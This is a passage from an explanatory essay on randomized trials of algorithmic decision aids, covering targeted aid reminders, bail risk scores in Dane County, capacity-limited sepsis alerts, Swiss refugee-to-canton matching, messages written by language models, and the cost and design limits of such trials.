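| Who sees the recommendation | Which cases reach the counsellor with a risk score | Do counsellors decide better with the score? |
| Which rule makes the recommendation | Whether the model or the usual rule picks the student | Does the model's rule lead to better outcomes? |

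The answers can differ. Tutoring may work even if the score has no effect, because counsellors ignore it or already know who is struggling. The score may also help, but no more than a much simpler rule would have.

### Which students to remind

In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) analysed an experiment of the first kind, with over 53,000 community college students in New York City. American students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. The City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural design organisation, sent emails and text messages to a random selection of students who had not yet renewed. The reminders raised the share who renewed by the June deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

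Because students received reminders at random, the researchers could use inverse probability weighting to estimate what any targeting rule would have achieved. They fitted each rule on part of the 2017 data and scored it on the rest. The next table shows how much of the benefit the university would have kept if it had reminded only half of the students instead of all of them.

| Half of the students to remind | Share of the full benefit |
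|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 50% |
| Least likely to renew without a reminder | Less than a third |
| Largest effect, estimated directly | 68% (95% interval 60% to 77%) |
| Largest effect, inferred from the chance of renewing | About 75% (67% to 84%) |

Targeting the students at highest risk of missing the deadline worked less well than choosing students at random. A text message is a weak intervention, and it seems to work best on people who are already close to acting. Some of the students least likely to meet the deadline had probably left college, and those no longer enrolled when the reminders went out responded less.

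The rule in the last row assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of renewing by the same number. If that number is 1.5, a reminder raises a 50% chance of renewing to 60%, a gain of 10 points, but it raises a 5% chance by only 2.3 points and a 95% chance by 1.6. The rule therefore favours students whose chance of renewing is near 50%. It did better than directly estimating the reminder's effect on each type of student, because those estimates were noisy even with this many students, whereas the chance of renewing without a reminder is easy to predict.

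Athey and colleagues compared the rules after the experiment, and the university did not put any of them into use. That matters little for text messages, which a computer sends to whomever the rule selects, but it would matter much more for tutoring, where staff decide how to act on the rule's list. The ranking may also differ for a stronger intervention. A counsellor who sat down with each student and filled in the form might be most helpful to students who were otherwise unlikely to submit it.

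### Showing judges a risk score

A court can randomise which cases come with a risk score, even though it would not randomise whom to jail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports on such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either releases the defendant without payment or imposes cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm, uses age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, new crime and new violent crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases.

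The researchers count a decision as an error if the judge imposes cash bail on somebody who would have committed no new crime after release, or releases somebody who goes on to commit one. They can't observe the first kind of error, because they don't know what people given cash bail would have done. Randomisation makes it possible to measure the change in these errors anyway. Here is an invented example with 100 defendants in each group:

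| | Released, no new crime | Released, new crime | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Judge with the score | 57 | 9 | 34 |

The groups were formed at random, so on average both contain the same number of people who would commit no new crime if released. The judge with the score released three fewer of these people, and so must have imposed cash bail on three more. Unnecessary bail rises by three and mistaken releases fall by one, so total errors rise by two. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many of the 30 or the 34 were errors.

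To compare the judge with the algorithm acting alone, the researchers look at the cases where the two disagree. If the judge released a defendant for whom the algorithm recommended bail, the outcome is on record. If the judge imposed bail but the algorithm would have released the defendant, the outcome of release is unknown, so the researchers calculate the best and worst possible results. This method works for any decision rule, including one devised after the trial.

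In the 1,891 cases analysed, judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but their error rate did not change significantly. The algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge did, with no clear difference in mistaken releases overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, an open language model that is now old, and asked it to choose. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and would have imposed more unnecessary bail in every group they examined.

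These findings seem to conflict with the bail studies based on natural experiments, in which algorithms usually did better than judges at the same rate of release or detention. In Dane County, however, the algorithm's recommendations were stricter than the judges' decisions, and a stricter cutoff leads to more unnecessary bail even if the algorithm ranks people well. The trial is therefore evidence against using these recommendations unchanged, but weaker evidence against the ranking behind them.

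The data are interim, covering about 40% of the cases enrolled, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method. They also define an error only by what defendants would do if released. Bail counts as correct for anyone who would commit a crime, whether or not bail would prevent it, so the results measure how well judges identify high-risk defendants rather than defendants whom bail would keep from committing one.

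### When staff cannot act on every alert

A judge has to decide every case, but a hospital or school may not have the staff to follow up every alert. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses systems in which an alert makes a person more likely to get help but doesn't guarantee it, some people get help without an alert, and only a limited number of people can be helped.

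A small invented example shows how a more accurate model can bring no extra benefit. A ward has 100 patients, ten of whom are developing sepsis, and the hospital allows ten alerts per shift. Staff check 60% of patients with an alert and 10% of the others. Two models each rank six of the sepsis patients at the very top. Model A puts the other four halfway down its list, while model B puts them in 11th to 14th place. Model B discriminates far better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 compared with 0.80. With either model, though, staff can expect to check

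6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 = 4

of the ten sepsis patients. Persuading staff to check 90% of alerts would raise this to 5.8 with either model. Model B becomes more useful only if the hospital allows more alerts. With 14, staff would reach six sepsis patients using model B and still only four using model A.

The best number of alerts depends on capacity too. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, 100 people's chances of needing help are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the model ranks them perfectly. Each person has a 10% chance of asking for help, or 60% if flagged. There are 20 places, which are assigned at random if more than 20 people ask.

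| People flagged | Requests | Places used | People in need who get help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| 30 | 25 | 20 | 14.2 |
| 40 | 30 | 20 | 14.0 |

Flagging ten people leaves places empty. Flagging 30 produces more requests than places, but it shifts places away from people who ask unprompted, who mostly need help less. Flagging more than 30 adds people with less need, who start to take places from those with the most. With 40 places, the best policy would be to flag 60 people.

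Chan and colleagues simulated a sepsis alert system using records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight New York hospitals. A widely available commercial model had an area under the curve of 0.826, and one they trained had 0.806. When a physician assistant could check only 10 to 30 of the 200 patients on a shift, their own model led to timely checks for 13% more sepsis patients on average, and up to 23% more. It performed better at the top of the list, the only part the assistant had time to check. Choosing the alert threshold without accounting for this limit lost up to 40% of the benefit.

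The response rates of 10% and 60% came from consulting a clinician, and the simulation counts the patients staff reach in time, not those whom treatment saves. Still, a hospital that tests an alert system with extra staff may see a benefit that disappears under normal staffing, and a good model may fail a trial because nobody had time to respond.

### The Swiss refugee trial

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, September 2026) reports a trial of the disputed algorithm for matching refugees to places. The trial took place in Switzerland, where the government assigns refugees to one of 26 cantons. From January 2020 to June 2023, a coin flip for each case (one person or a family) decided whether the placement officer received the algorithm's recommendation or one drawn at random from the available places. The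 random draw approximates the usual procedure. Officers did not know where a recommendation came from, and they followed about 97% of each kind.

The two groups had separate but identical quotas for each canton and for the main nationalities. The algorithm could therefore change which people went to each canton but not how many, so it couldn't improve its results by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

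In the first 2,000 cases with complete records, adults in the usual group worked in 22.3% of months during their first three years. The algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.05 to 4.3). The benefit grew with time. In the 36th month, at least one adult was working in 47.7% of cases in the usual group, and the algorithm added 5.2 points (1.1 to 9.3).

The gain came almost entirely from people placed in 2022 and 2023, for whom it was 3.9 points on the main measure. For 2020 and 2021, the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. They suggest that models trained on pre-pandemic data poorly predicted which cantons would suit people during the pandemic. In 2020 and 2021, sending someone to the canton the algorithm ranked first instead of one ranked slightly lower made little difference to employment. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not planned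 the comparison between periods, and the evidence for a difference is moderate (p = 0.04, or 0.07 without adjusting for the refugees' characteristics).

The trial also provides a rare check on a re-analysis of past decisions. The original study predicted that the algorithm would raise employment in the third year from 15% to 26%, a gain of 11 points. The closest figure from the trial is 4.6 points (0.8 to 8.5), less than half the predicted gain. Part of the difference arose because the version in the trial had to obey nationality quotas, used fewer facts about each person and placed people one at a time as they arrived. When the researchers used the model to predict the gain from the policy as it ran in 2022 and 2023, they got 3.0 points, close to the 3.9 observed.

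Even the smaller gain seems worthwhile. Bansak and colleagues estimate it at 0.7 extra months of work per adult, worth about 1,365 Swiss francs to the government, against an assumed running cost of 50 francs, which excludes the cost of developing the system. The researchers built the algorithm they were testing, but they registered their analysis plan before receiving any employment data, and the outcomes came from government records. Blinding the officers made the comparison fair, but it also meant the trial couldn't test how they would treat a recommendation they knew came from an AI.

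### Interventions written by a language model

A language model can write an intervention and also choose who gets it. A convincing test would compare the model's version with one a person designed and measure what people then do. Many studies lack either the comparison or the measurement. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4's messages for heart patients scored higher than those from laypeople and health professionals, but the patients were fictional. It criticises earlier work on such messages for small samples, short durations and a lack of data on real-world behaviour.

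In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured electricity and hot water use among 233 students in Beijing dormitories, who were randomly assigned to one of three kinds of weekly message for five weeks. One group received a text report on their use, another received the same report as an image, and the third received the image plus advice that a language model wrote for each student, based on their recent use and earlier messages. Compared with the text group, students with personal advice used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less electricity per room per day (p = 0.014), and their electricity saving rate was 18.3 percentage points higher. Their hot water saving rate was 9.8 points higher, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.087). The image alone brought no clear improvement.

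The advice probably reduced electricity use, though the analysis covers only the 169 students with enough valid readings. Neither comparison group got any advice, so the trial does not show whether the language model's advice worked better than a standard list of energy-saving tips would have.

In the two online experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), people read six charity appeals, some written by GPT-4.5 and some by humans, and could donate part of a 10-cent bonus. In one experiment the human writers had a background in behavioural science, and in the other they were laypeople with an incentive to raise as much as possible. The model's appeals did better, whether or not they were personalised. The donations were real but tiny, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

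Across studies of persuasion more generally, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people. The pooled estimate favoured the models by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from -0.05 to 0.09. About three-quarters of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies, so models may have been clearly better in some settings and worse in others. The studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

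### What trials cost

The Immigration Policy Lab (2018), the research group behind the Swiss algorithm, announced the pilot in May 2018, more than eight years before the results appeared. Three of those years were unavoidable because the trial measured employment over three years. The trial was also barely large enough. Its standard error was about 1.1 points, so it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect was at least about 3 points, which is larger than the effect it found.

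Comparing two good AI systems takes even more cases, because they often recommend the same thing. If they disagree about one case in ten, the average difference in outcomes across all cases is a tenth of the difference in the cases where they disagree, and detecting it takes about 100 times as many cases as detecting the larger difference. Researchers can reduce this to about ten times as many by running both systems first and randomising only the cases where they disagree.

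Consent can be difficult too. The students in Beijing agreed to take part and were paid, but an ethics board waived consent for the refugees in Switzerland because the study was built into routine placements. The waiver seems defensible because the government would have assigned the refugees to a canton anyway and nobody knew which method was better. It would be much harder to justify withholding a treatment that doctors already had good reason to think worked.

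In many trials, what happens to one group affects the other. Suppose a school has 20 tutoring places and flags a random half of its struggling students. If the flagged students take 15 places and the others take 5, the flags appear to have got ten more students into tutoring, but the school tutors 20 students either way. The Swiss researchers avoided such competition by giving each group its own quotas, but the algorithm could then choose from only about half of the places and probably found fewer good matches. In Beijing, the researchers enrolled no more than one student per room and assigned friends who signed up together to the same group. Separation is harder when the same judge handles cases with and without scores, because seeing the scores in some cases may change how the judge thinks about the rest. This would make the score's effect look smaller.

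A model may be obsolete by the time its trial results are reported. The Swiss agency retrained its model about every three months but kept the same method throughout, although better methods had become available. The Beijing messages came from OpenAI's o1 family, which newer models have since overtaken. Researchers can use bounds like those for successor models in the bail demonstration to apply some of the evidence to newer models. An agency could also keep randomising a small share of its decisions after the trial ends to test each new version, though the results would come slowly.

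Some policies can't be tested in a trial. A government can sometimes introduce a programme in randomly chosen places first, as Mexico did with its school grants, but it can't set a different central bank interest rate for each town. If it closes its borders in an epidemic, there is no otherwise identical country with open borders for comparison. Trying the policy again later wouldn't solve the problem, because people would remember the first attempt and circumstances would have changed.
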